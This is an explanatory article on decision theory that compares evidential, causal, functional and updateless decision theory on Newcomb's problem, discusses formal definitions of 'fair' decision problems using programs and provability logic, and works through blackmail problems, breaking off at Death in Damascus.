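# Whether any decision theory is optimal on all fair problems, and what bargaining does to the question

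## Newcomb's problem, the rival theories and the optimality claim

Decision theory, a field shared by philosophy, economics and mathematics, studies how an agent should choose among its options. A decision theory is a rule that takes a description of a decision problem and returns an action or a whole plan of action. Under all the leading rules, the agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rules agree on most everyday choices. They disagree when something is correlated with the agent's choice but not caused by it. The usual example is a predictor's earlier guess about what the agent will choose.

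One obvious way to rank decision rules that disagree is to see whose followers end up better off. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a new rule on the ground that agents who follow it get more of what they want. They also suggested that some rule of this kind might do at least as well as every rival on every "fair" problem. Nobody can check that suggestion without defining "fair" and specifying what it means to do well across a whole class of problems.

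### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in box B if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty if she forecast two-boxing. She has since gone away. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor has been right 99% of the time. Dollars here stand for units of utility, so a second million is worth as much as the first.

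| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the predictor predicted, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. But a reliable predictor makes the $0 and $1,001,000 outcomes rare, and someone who looks only at the two common outcomes will want to be a one-boxer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nozick built the case to bring two standard principles into conflict. The first, dominance, is to take the option that is better in every state of the world. The second is to maximise expected utility, with probabilities conditional on the act.

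### Four ways to imagine a choice

To compare options, an agent has to imagine what would happen under each of them, including the ones she will never take. Yudkowsky and Soares call such an imagined situation a hypothetical, and they write expected utility, after Allan Gibbard and William Harper, as

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an action, x is everything the agent has observed, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes and U gives their utilities. P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) is the probability of outcome oⱼ in the hypothetical where the agent does a after observing x. The theories differ in how they define this hypothetical, which the hooked arrow represents.

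Evidential decision theory (EDT) interprets the arrow as ordinary conditional probability, P(oⱼ | x, a). For each act a, the agent supposes she has learned that she did a, and she picks the act that would be the best news. Every correlation between act and outcome counts, whatever its source. Critics think this is the wrong way to imagine performing an act. Suppose someone can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. Yet if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer. EDT also cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain she will not perform, because probabilities conditional on an act with probability zero are undefined.

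Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces conditioning with intervention. The agent imagines changing her physical act, along with whatever it causes, and holds the rest of the world fixed. Philosophers have formulated CDT in several ways, and Yudkowsky and Soares use the version based on Judea Pearl's work on causation. In this version, the agent's model of the world is a probability distribution plus a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The operation do(Act = a) sets the act to a and recalculates only what lies downstream of it in the graph. A prediction made yesterday is not downstream of today's act, so its probability stays the same.

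Functional decision theory (FDT) also uses the do operation, but applies it to a variable for the output of the agent's decision function, where CDT applies it to a variable for the act. Its defenders treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which other things in the world may also compute or model. Two working calculators will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum, though neither causes the other's display. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from coincidence: if both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one would leave the other pink. An FDT agent imagines her decision function giving a certain output and lets everything that subjunctively depends on that output change too, including her act and any competent prediction of it.

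MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes EDT as "choose the most auspicious action", CDT as "choose the action that has the best effects", and FDT as looking to the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". FDT's version requires reasoning about impossible hypotheticals, because a function that returns "one-box" on some input does so by mathematical necessity and could not return "two-box". Yudkowsky and Soares give their agent a ready-made graph of what varies with what, and they describe the lack of a method for finding such graphs as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

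Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to an online post by Wei Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code and a string X holding all its memories and sensory data, and which must choose an output string Y. In the later form that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote down, the agent does its main calculation before it looks at X. It runs through every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and computes

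EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible courses of events E, M(f, E) is the weight of E on the supposition that the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent picks the best mapping f\*, and on receiving X it returns f\*(X). Such a mapping is a policy. An agent with two possible observations and two available actions has four policies to compare.

The name "updateless" refers to the agent choosing a policy before it updates on what it sees. Choosing an act after the observation often leads to the same behaviour, but the two methods can give different results when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do if it made a particular observation.

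*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes UDT as combining the choice of policies with intervention on the algorithm's output. FDT includes the same intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies, and that they present the single-action version because it is easier to explain. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. "FDT" can therefore refer to either of two rules, and a claim about bargaining, for example, needs to specify which.

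| Theory | What the agent varies | What varies along with it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | the news that she did a | everything correlated with the act |
| CDT | her physical act | everything the act causes |
| FDT | the output of her decision function | everything that depends on that function |
| UDT | her whole policy, before any observation | everything that depends on the policy |

### The sums with a 99% predictor

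For an EDT agent, one-boxing makes it 99% probable that box B is full, and two-boxing makes it 1% probable. The expected payoffs are

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in their evidential calculation, a slip that they do not repeat for FDT.) The FDT agent gets the same two numbers by a different route. When she sets her function's output to "one-box", the prediction moves with it, because the predictor was modelling that very function. UDT adds nothing here, since the agent observes nothing that bears on the choice and her two policies are just the two acts.

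The CDT agent calculates differently. Her choice does not affect what is in box B, so she uses the same probability p that it is full whether she one-boxes or two-boxes. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so it is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

She has judged the predictor correctly. If she can follow her own reasoning, she knows she is a two-boxer, so she puts p at about 0.01. She then compares $10,000 with $11,000 and takes the $11,000, which is also what two-boxers earn on average. She can agree that one-boxers average $990,000, but she thinks this figure describes people whose box the predictor had filled before they chose, and that nothing she does now will put her among them. A perfect predictor would not change her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article reports the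 causal view that a one-boxer who wins the million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this appeal to dominance just restates CDT, because it holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, and whether to do so is the point in dispute. If the prediction varies with the output of the decision function, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. They argue that each way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between the theories, and they prefer to compare winnings. Causal decision theorists do not accept winnings as a neutral test. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls two-boxing rational even in a variant with transparent boxes where nearly all the one-boxers leave with a million dollars.

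### The claim

If any problem is allowed, no decision theory wins the most in every one. For any theory, someone can invent a problem that penalises agents for following it. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to exactly those agents who follow EDT. A predictor could reward agents whose rule is to pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and punish everybody else. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that "no one decision theory outperforms all others in all settings".

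They therefore restrict the comparison to fair problems, which they define informally as those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. The mind reader's prize for EDT fails this test because it is given for how the agent decides. Newcomb's problem passes, they say, because its predictor responds only to whether the agent will take one box, not to how the agent reaches that choice. They then claim that there may be a general-purpose decision theory that matches or outperforms all rivals on fair problems, if a satisfactory notion of fairness can be formalised.

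That is a conditional claim about a possibility, and the support for it is modest. FDT appeared to them superior to CDT and EDT on fair problems, and they had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem where it loses to a rival. But they are the theory's own proponents, and the cases they worked through were mostly well-known dilemmas from the literature. At one point they go further and credit an agent who reasons in FDT's way with "the optimal predisposition for whatever fair dilemma she encounters". In their conclusion they take back much of this, saying that they do not know whether FDT is optimal among decision theories, or even what optimality consists in on a formal level. They also ask for a simple formal criterion to separate fair dilemmas from unfair ones. In the abstract of the later journal article, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) claim only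 that FDT solves certain counterexamples to EDT and CDT.

### Agents and environments as programs

One way to make the claim precise is to write both sides of a decision problem as computer programs. Soares and Fallenstein do this with a program A for the agent, which returns a policy, and a program E for the environment, which contains A and computes the outcome. An environment program of this sort is a decision problem with an empty slot where the agent goes. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor takes a few lines:

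```
E(A):
    prediction = A()
    if prediction is "one-box":  box_B = 1,000,000
    otherwise:                   box_B = 0
    choice = A()
    if choice is "one-box":      return box_B
    otherwise:                   return box_B + 1,000
```

The environment runs A twice, once to predict the agent's choice and once to find out what the agent actually does. If A is deterministic, both runs give the same answer, so a one-boxing program earns $1,000,000 and a two-boxing program earns $1,000. The other two cells of the payoff table cannot occur. To model the 99% predictor, the environment flips its prediction one time in a hundred, and the average payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, as before.

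A predictor need not run the agent itself. The environment program might contain a version of A rewritten in another programming language, or examine A's source code and prove what A will return. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it is generally hard to recognise when two pieces of code implement the same algorithm, which is one reason nobody has a procedure for drawing FDT's graph.

In this setting, a decision theory is a method for deriving an output for A from a description of E. To compare theories, we put the programs they yield into the same slot, run E, and compare the payoffs. Hypotheticals are a problem here because A is a fixed program with one output, yet the agent has to work out what E would return if that output were different.

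This version of the optimality claim leaves several things unspecified, including which environments count as fair. An environment program can do anything with the agent's code, such as pay a million dollars to any program whose text matches a standard implementation of CDT. Defenders of the claim need to exclude that environment, but they cannot exclude every environment that reads the agent's code, because a predictor reads it too. Whether the claim holds may depend on which environments they allow, since all the theories tie if the class is narrow enough and none can be optimal if it is wide enough.

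"Matches or outperforms all rivals" is just as unsettled. It could mean on every problem in the class or on average over the class. The rivals could be the handful of theories that philosophers defend or any program at all, including one whose only instruction is "take box B" and which happens to be run on a problem where that is the best choice. A theorem would also have to specify exactly which theory it is about. FDT as published requires a graph that nobody knows how to construct in general, its authors prefer a version that they do not write out, and UDT has more than one formulation. Two programs that both fit the description of FDT could earn different amounts in the same environment.

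## What makes a decision problem fair

Testing whether FDT does best on every fair problem requires a definition of "fair". Yudkowsky (2010) made an early attempt in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which presents a forerunner of FDT. He calls a dilemma fair if doing worse on it than other agents reflects badly on an agent's rationality. This explains the purpose of the term, but not which dilemmas qualify. He adds that the agent must lose systematically, not through one piece of bad luck, and must be able to foresee the loss.

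These conditions are still too permissive. Suppose a gene makes people like chewing gum and also raises their risk of fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum offers some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Someone who has the gene and chews gum will do much worse on average than an abstainer without the gene, and she knows it. But chewing is the better choice for both. The gap in their prospects comes mostly from the gene, so it is poor evidence of how well either of them reasons.

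Yudkowsky also describes a dilemma he calls the Alphabetical Box. In its milder version, box A contains a million dollars only if a predictor believes that the agent will choose her box by alphabetical order. An agent who takes box A because it comes first gets the million, but one who takes it because she has calculated that it is the better choice finds it empty. The payoff therefore depends on how the agent chooses, not only on which box she takes.

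Defenders of CDT say much the same about Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper argued that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich, and that this is no criticism of rational people. Yudkowsky replied, and later repeated with Soares, that Newcomb's predictor pays all predictable one-boxers the same.

### Actions and decisions

Yudkowsky calls a problem decision-determined if all agents who make the same decision get the same payoff, whatever algorithm led them to it. Most problems in the literature meet this condition. Anyone who draws a payoff table with one row for each choice assumes it, since the table has no separate rows for agents who reach the same choice in different ways.

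A decision problem can be unfair even if everyone who made the same choice got the same outcome. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone sick for a week, while vaccine B makes people of one genotype sick for a month and people of the other sick for only a day. By coincidence, everyone who has taken B had the first genotype. So everyone who took A was sick for a week and everyone who took B was sick for a month, as if the vaccine alone determined the outcome. But someone of the second genotype who knows the facts would be foolish to take A.

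Yudkowsky therefore puts the condition on the mechanism that computes the outcome. No step may use any property of the agent except her choice in a decision she faces during the dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism uses her choice twice, once when the predictor fills or empties box B and again when she takes her boxes. These are the two calls to A in the program given earlier. The mechanism may also involve chance. If the predictor is right only 90% of the time, two one-boxers face the same odds even though they can end up with different amounts.

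Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails this test. In a footnote, Nozick specifies that the predictor leaves box B empty if she predicts that the agent will decide by flipping a coin. An agent who takes one box because of a coin flip then does worse than one who reasons their way to the same choice. Yudkowsky removes the clause by assuming either that the agent has no coin or that the predictor can foresee how it will land.

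He calls a problem action-determined if its mechanism depends only on actions that the agent has already taken. CDT does as well as any rule on these problems, because the agent's choice matters only through the effects of her act. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but not the reverse. Newcomb's problem is the standard counterexample, since the predictor responds to a choice that the agent has not yet made. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept that fairness matters and still call Newcomb's problem unfair, by counting only action-determined problems as fair.

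One argument for insisting on it is that decisions are supposed to affect the world through actions. On this view, a predictor who responds to a decision before anyone acts on it is as arbitrary as one who pays people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky replies with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver could take her to safety. The rescue would cost him $20 in food and petrol, and in Yudkowsky's version he will make the trip only if he expects her to pay him $100 once she is home. He wants to make a profit, not to reward irrationality. People judge one another's trustworthiness this way with some success, so the dependence on a future choice is not an artificial feature of Newcomb's problem.

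This is a good reason not to restrict the class to action-determined problems. But Yudkowsky admits that the realistic version of Parfit's case is not decision-determined either. Some people blush more readily than others, and some sincerely believe they will pay and then don't. The driver's guess will depend partly on these differences.

Yudkowsky also imagines an agent called Gloria, who knows exactly how decisions map to payoffs in any decision-determined problem and makes the decision with the highest expected payoff. By definition, no other agent can systematically outperform her on these problems. But a decision theory has to work out the mapping from a description of the problem, so imagining Gloria does not prove that any actual theory is optimal.

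### Later definitions and some test cases

The 2017 definition by Yudkowsky and Soares requires accurate beliefs, which rules out cases where a sound rule fails because someone has misinformed the agent. It also requires that the outcome depend only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand, which rules out penalties for behaviour elsewhere. For example, a mind reader who pays a million dollars to anyone who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem is responding to behaviour in a different dilemma from the one the agent is facing.

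They admit in a footnote that this definition has technical problems. A game could punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of some particular FDT agent. The payoff depends only on what the player does, so the game is fair under a literal reading of the definition, but they consider it intuitively unfair to that agent.

In another common definition, used by writers on logical decision theory (the family that includes FDT and UDT), a class of problems is fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. The word "directly" is needed because an agent's algorithm always affects her payoff by producing her choices. For example, a problem is fair if anyone who picks X over Y gets $10, but unfair if only those who pick X because it comes first in the alphabet get the money.

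The mention of policies matters in Parfit's case. If the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller who would not pay never reaches home, so she never faces the choice of whether to pay. Under Yudkowsky's 2010 rule, the mechanism may refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces. Read strictly, the rule excludes this case, but Yudkowsky treats it as decision-determined when the driver is an ideal predictor. The conflict disappears if the mechanism may refer to a policy, because a policy includes what the traveller would do in situations that never arise.

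To test whether these definitions separate behaviour from attitude, suppose the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to consciously endorse one-boxing, whatever the agent then does. Someone who endorses one-boxing but misunderstands the instructions and takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. Someone who endorses two-boxing and takes both boxes gets $1,000. They behave the same way but receive different payoffs, so the problem is unfair. Yudkowsky's account of a decision gives the same result. He counts only the action the agent ends up taking, not any resolution along the way, and he treats a slip such as a seizure as a chance event after the decision.

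| Problem | Action-determined | Decision-determined | Depends on behaviour in the dilemma | Depends on choices and policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prize for choosing alphabetically | no | no | no | no |
| Newcomb's problem | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A prize for endorsing one-boxing | no | no | no | no |
| Parfit's case with a perfect predictor | no | not on a strict reading | yes, if choices never faced count | yes |

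### Newcomb's problem as a program without inputs

Proving anything about fair problems requires a definition of fairness that applies to formal objects. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who worked on mathematical versions of UDT, wrote Newcomb's problem in a form that many later posts use. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), the universe is a program U() that calls the agent, a program A(). A() outputs 1 to take one box and 2 to take both.

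```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The earlier program E(A) took an agent as input. Here the agent is already part of the program, so U() takes no input and has one fixed value. The agent has to find out how that value depends on its own output.

A() can do this by holding a copy of U()'s source code and reasoning about it. It can refer to itself in the same way, because a standard technique called quining lets a program contain a description of its own source code. A() cannot do this by running U(), because U() would call A(), which would call U() again, and neither program would ever finish.

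If A() = 1, the second line of U() sets box2 to 1,000,000, and the last line returns it. If A() = 2, box2 is 0 and U() returns 1,000. Anyone can prove both statements from the text of U() without looking inside A(). Slepnev's agent searches for proofs of this kind, one for each action, and takes the action with the highest payoff. It needs an extra rule against misleading proofs, which arise because one of the two conditions is always false.

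The program treats all one-boxers alike because it uses A() only by calling it and checking the output. A formal definition of fairness has to include this program and exclude those whose payoffs depend directly on the text of the agent's code, such as one that interprets the code as a long number and pays a dollar if the number is prime.

### A logic of what can be proved

Provability logic offers one way to do this. It starts from Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Logicians can encode PA's formulas and proofs as numbers, so for any sentence φ, PA can express "PA proves φ" as a sentence of arithmetic.

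Gödel–Löb logic (GL) describes provability in PA without the details of the encoding. Its formulas are built from letters that stand for sentences, the usual logical connectives, and a box, □, where □φ means "PA proves φ". ⊤ stands for a trivial truth and ⊥ for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

Besides the ordinary laws of propositional logic, GL has two axioms about the box:

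- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)
- □(□φ → φ) → □φ

The first axiom is that if PA proves an implication and its "if" part, it also proves its "then" part. The second is Löb's theorem, that if PA proves that φ is true provided φ is provable, then PA proves φ. GL also has a rule that allows it to conclude □φ once φ has been proved. Substituting ⊥ for φ in Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether GL proves any given formula. A computer can therefore solve some decision problems without searching through all the proofs of arithmetic.

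### Agents and problems as formulas

In this setting, an agent with m available actions is a sequence of formulas A₁, …, Aₘ. The formula Aᵢ means "the agent takes action i", and GL must prove that exactly one of these formulas is true. A universe is a similar sequence U₁, …, Uₙ, where U₁ means that the best outcome occurs, U₂ the next best, and so on.

A decision problem is a universe with a slot for an agent. We can write it as P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), where a stands for the agent's sequence of actions and Pᵢ(a) is the condition under which outcome i occurs. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has two possible outcomes: the agent gets either the million or the thousand. If a₁ means taking one box, then P₁(a), the condition for getting the million, is a₁, and P₂(a), the condition for getting the thousand, is ¬a₁.

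A decision theory is an agent with a slot for a universe, written T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), in which every mention of the universe must be inside a box. A theory may include the rule "take action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome occurs", but not "take action 1 if the best outcome occurs". This restriction is the logical counterpart of letting A() reason about U() but not run it. A decision problem has no such restriction, because the universe can run the agent.

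Putting a theory and a problem together makes each refer to the other. The theory's action depends on what PA can prove about the outcome, and the outcome depends on the action. A result called the fixed-point theorem ensures that this circle has a solution. If a letter p occurs in a formula only inside boxes, there is a sentence that does not contain p and is provably equivalent to the result of putting that sentence in place of p. Any two such sentences are provably equivalent to each other. Since T mentions the universe only inside boxes, the combined formula T(P(a)) mentions the agent only inside boxes, and the theorem applies. So there is an agent A for which GL proves

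A ↔ T(P(A))

and the outcome is P(A). Every pairing of a theory with a problem therefore has exactly one result, up to provable equivalence.

For example, an agent following a crude theory might take one box if PA proves that it gets the million, and otherwise take both. In Newcomb's problem it gets the million if and only if it takes one box, so A₁, the statement that it takes one box, satisfies A₁ ↔ □A₁. PA can prove this equivalence, and therefore that if A₁ is provable, then A₁ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A₁, so the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

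One perverse theory takes one box exactly when PA proves that the agent will not get the million. Its action must satisfy A₁ ↔ □¬A₁, whose solution is □⊥, so the agent takes one box if and only if PA is inconsistent. Assuming that PA is consistent, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. PA cannot prove this, because doing so would amount to proving PA's own consistency. The result of a pairing can thus be fully determined even when PA cannot prove what it is.

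### Extensional problems

We can now state the idea that only the agent's actions matter as a formula. A problem P is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Here a and b stand for any two agents, and a ↔ b means that a₁ ↔ b₁, a₂ ↔ b₂ and so on for every action. In words, two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Because a and b can be agents that nobody has built, a coincidence like the one in the vaccine records would not satisfy the definition.

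The condition is easy to check when the agent's action occurs only outside boxes. The outcome is then a logical combination of the statements a₁, …, aₘ and perhaps some fixed facts. GL proves that replacing each of these statements with one that has the same truth value doesn't change the truth value of the combination, because this follows from propositional logic. For Newcomb's problem, the condition on the million is just that if a₁ and b₁ have the same truth value, then they have the same truth value.

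This argument fails when the action occurs inside the provability operator □. Consider a predictor who puts a million dollars in box B only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. One agent has ⊤ as its formula for one-boxing, so it takes one box and PA can prove that it does. Another has ¬□⊥, so it takes one box if PA is consistent. Assuming that PA is consistent, both agents take one box, but PA cannot prove that the second does. The predictor therefore leaves the second agent's box empty, and that agent gets nothing while the first gets a million dollars.

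In GL, equivalent formulas can replace each other only when GL can prove the equivalence. So if GL proves that two agents always act alike, every modal decision problem treats them alike. Extensionality is a stronger condition, because it requires the same treatment whenever the two agents in fact act alike, whether or not anybody can prove it.

The modal setting leaves out the crudest unfair problems even before we impose extensionality. A formula can refer to the agent only through statements about which action it takes, so it cannot depend on whether the agent's source code is a prime number or contains an instruction to sort options alphabetically. The setting also leaves out chance and observations, at least in this simple form. We could model the 99% predictor by treating each lottery over payoffs as a single outcome, and an agent who observes something before choosing by treating each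 of her possible policies as a single action.

Every extensional problem has a fixed function f from actions to outcomes, so whoever takes action i gets f(i). Gloria knew this function, but an agent that relies on proofs may be unable to find it. In one such problem, the better outcome occurs exactly when a₁ ↔ ¬□⊥ is true. The problem is provably extensional because the agent's action is outside the box. Action 1 gets the better outcome if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A provably extensional problem can also have boxes that contain facts about some other fixed agent, so a fair problem could still be designed to defeat a particular theory.

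### Slepnev's three classes

Slepnev has said that he defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT: problems in provability logic, single-player games in extensive form, and programs with access to a halting oracle.

A game in extensive form is a tree in which the player moves at some branching points, chance moves at others, and every path ends in a payoff. If the player cannot tell some points apart, her strategy must prescribe the same move at all of them. Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, developed this class of games in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014). Newcomb's problem belongs to the class if the player moves twice, once inside the predictor's model of her and once for real. She cannot tell which situation she is in, so she must make the same move in both. One-boxing then leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000. These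 games are fair by construction because the tree contains no information about how the player reached her decision.

To draw the tree, someone must already have found every place in the world where the agent's decision occurs. The model also covers only one player. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* makes the stronger claim that UDT itself breaks down where the single-player model does, and gives problems with several agents as the main case.

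A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which no ordinary computer can do. Slepnev's agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses the oracle to find out whether a statement has a proof of any length, since a search for a proof stops only if there is one. If some action has no provable payoff, the agent gives up "because the universe is unfair". A commenter on the post similarly describes fair problems as those with easy proofs that link actions to payoffs, and says there is no good account yet of even slightly unfair ones, such as a prisoner's dilemma in which the two players have different payoffs.

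This last use of "fair" is not obviously the same as extensionality. Extensionality restricts how a problem assigns payoffs to agents, while the agent with the oracle must be able to prove what the payoffs are. Slepnev's "basically equivalent" is an informal remark, and the differences could matter in a theorem that uses one class instead of another.

None of these classes consists of ordinary programs running without an oracle, and Slepnev said he had not been able to define one that does. The definition of extensionality is easy to copy, by requiring that any two agent programs with the same output get the same payoff. But an agent without an oracle can only search for proofs up to some limit, and Slepnev complains that this limit is an arbitrary constant that cannot be derived from the universe program alone. The predictor has limits too, and may be able to predict a simple program but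 not a complicated one with the same output. Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which the agent can out-compute its predictor, does not translate into any of his classes, and he considers it unfair in spirit.

One idea from an earlier discussion was to admit only programs that split neatly into the agent and everything else. But Slepnev's agent does not receive the universe in this form and has to find the copies of itself in the code, which may be scrambled.

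Another proposal defines fairness over a long series of similar problems. Suppose the predictor uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. If an agent keeps following the same policy, the predictor eventually learns that policy, whatever the agent's source code. In the long run only the policy matters, so even Agent Simulates Predictor can count as fair. This version of fairness guarantees much less in any single early round, when the predictor is still learning and two agents with the same policy could get different payoffs.

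### Whether a fair class is worth defining

Wei Dai, whose post introduced UDT, doubts that defining a fair class is very useful. He asks whether it would be better to look for the decision theory that makes the best trade-offs on the problems that people, or the AI systems they build, will face. The only other purpose he sees for defining a fair class is to justify not solving certain problems. He does not think this makes sense for Agent Simulates Predictor, which seems to him solvable without doing worse on other problems.

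Another participant in the discussion had the opposite intuition, that doing well on problems of that kind means doing badly on others. Dai replied that if one theory does well on these problems and another does well on the rest, a combined theory could first determine which kind of problem it faces and then apply the appropriate theory.

The construction works if the environment responds only to the final choice. It is less convincing for the disputed problems, because the predictor in those problems tries to model the whole program, including the step that classifies the problem. A predictor who could foresee the simpler theory's choice might fail to foresee the combined theory's choice. The combined theory would then face a different prediction from the one that made the simpler theory successful. Dai's argument gives a reason to look for such a theory but does not show that one exists.

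A more basic argument for restricting which problems count is that no theory can win on every problem someone might invent. Critics answer that an agent does not choose its problems, and calling some of them unfair does not help it deal with them. They add that an agent can take into account any fact about the world or its own algorithm, and that an updateless agent already prepares for many possible situations according to how much it cares about each.

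Others would call a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. This standard would admit Agent Simulates Predictor, which its defenders see as a simplified model of bargaining. Dai's position is close to this, and Yudkowsky had a similar reason for taking Parfit's Hitchhiker seriously, since people try to predict one another in real life.

Dai's standard has a practical advantage over a formal definition because it would give little weight to prizes for alphabetical reasoning, which hardly anyone will ever meet. But it needs a distribution of problems, and nobody in this exchange supplied one. Someone who expects to meet mostly accurate predictors might rank the theories differently from someone who expects to meet mostly stubborn bargainers, whereas the claim about fair problems was supposed to hold for both.

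## Where the theories' payoffs differ, and whether payoffs can rank them

Newcomb's problem is fair under most definitions of fairness, and CDT earns far less on it than its rivals do. The same definitions also allow problems where EDT does poorly and a few where only FDT does well. If payoffs can rank decision theories, the ranking will come from these problems.

### Two blackmail problems

In the evidential blackmail problem of Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that trades shares sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal. She also predicts, perfectly, whether the agent would pay her $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.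 The message explains this procedure and asks for the money, but doesn't reveal which case holds.

An EDT agent that gets the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected losses are

- for an agent that would pay: 0.996 × $100m + 0.004 × $150m = $100.2m
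- for an agent that would refuse: 0.004 × $150m = $0.6m

Both agents face the same 0.4% risk of a scandal, so the $99.6 million difference comes entirely from payments to the researcher. CDT refuses to pay because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. FDT also refuses, because the agent's decision function affects whether the message arrives but not whether there is a scandal.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the same story with smaller sums and a house that may have termites, and call it XOR blackmail. They use it to answer a standard defence of EDT, the claim that an agent who knows her own inclinations already has the evidence her act would provide, and so has no reason to choose an act for that evidence. The defence doesn't help here, because the EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly and knows that she is going to pay.

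CDT agents also lose money in the mechanical blackmail problem. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

When the demand arrives, EDT and CDT agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A blackmailer who predicts this perfectly blackmails them every time. An FDT agent would refuse, so the blackmailer never starts the program and the agent loses nothing.

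Suppose instead that the blackmailer sometimes wrongly expects a refuser to pay, with probability e. Refusers then lose e × $1,000,000 on average, while payers lose $1,000, so refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusers lose $900 on average, and FDT recommends refusing, even to an agent who already has the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares add that FDT recommends paying at an error rate of "0.011%", which appears to be a slip for 0.11%. Refusers would lose only $110 on average at 0.011%, but $1,100 at 0.11%.

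The break-even error rate is the sum demanded divided by the damage threatened. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the agent must pay $100 million to stop a computer virus that would cost it $150 million, so refusing is the better policy unless the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers more than two-thirds of the time.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced the Death in Damascus problem to decision theory. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death predicts people perfectly and writes down in advance where he will collect each of them. An agent meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Surviving would be worth $1,000,000 to her, but Death will be waiting in whichever city she chooses. EDT and FDT agents stay and save the $1,000.

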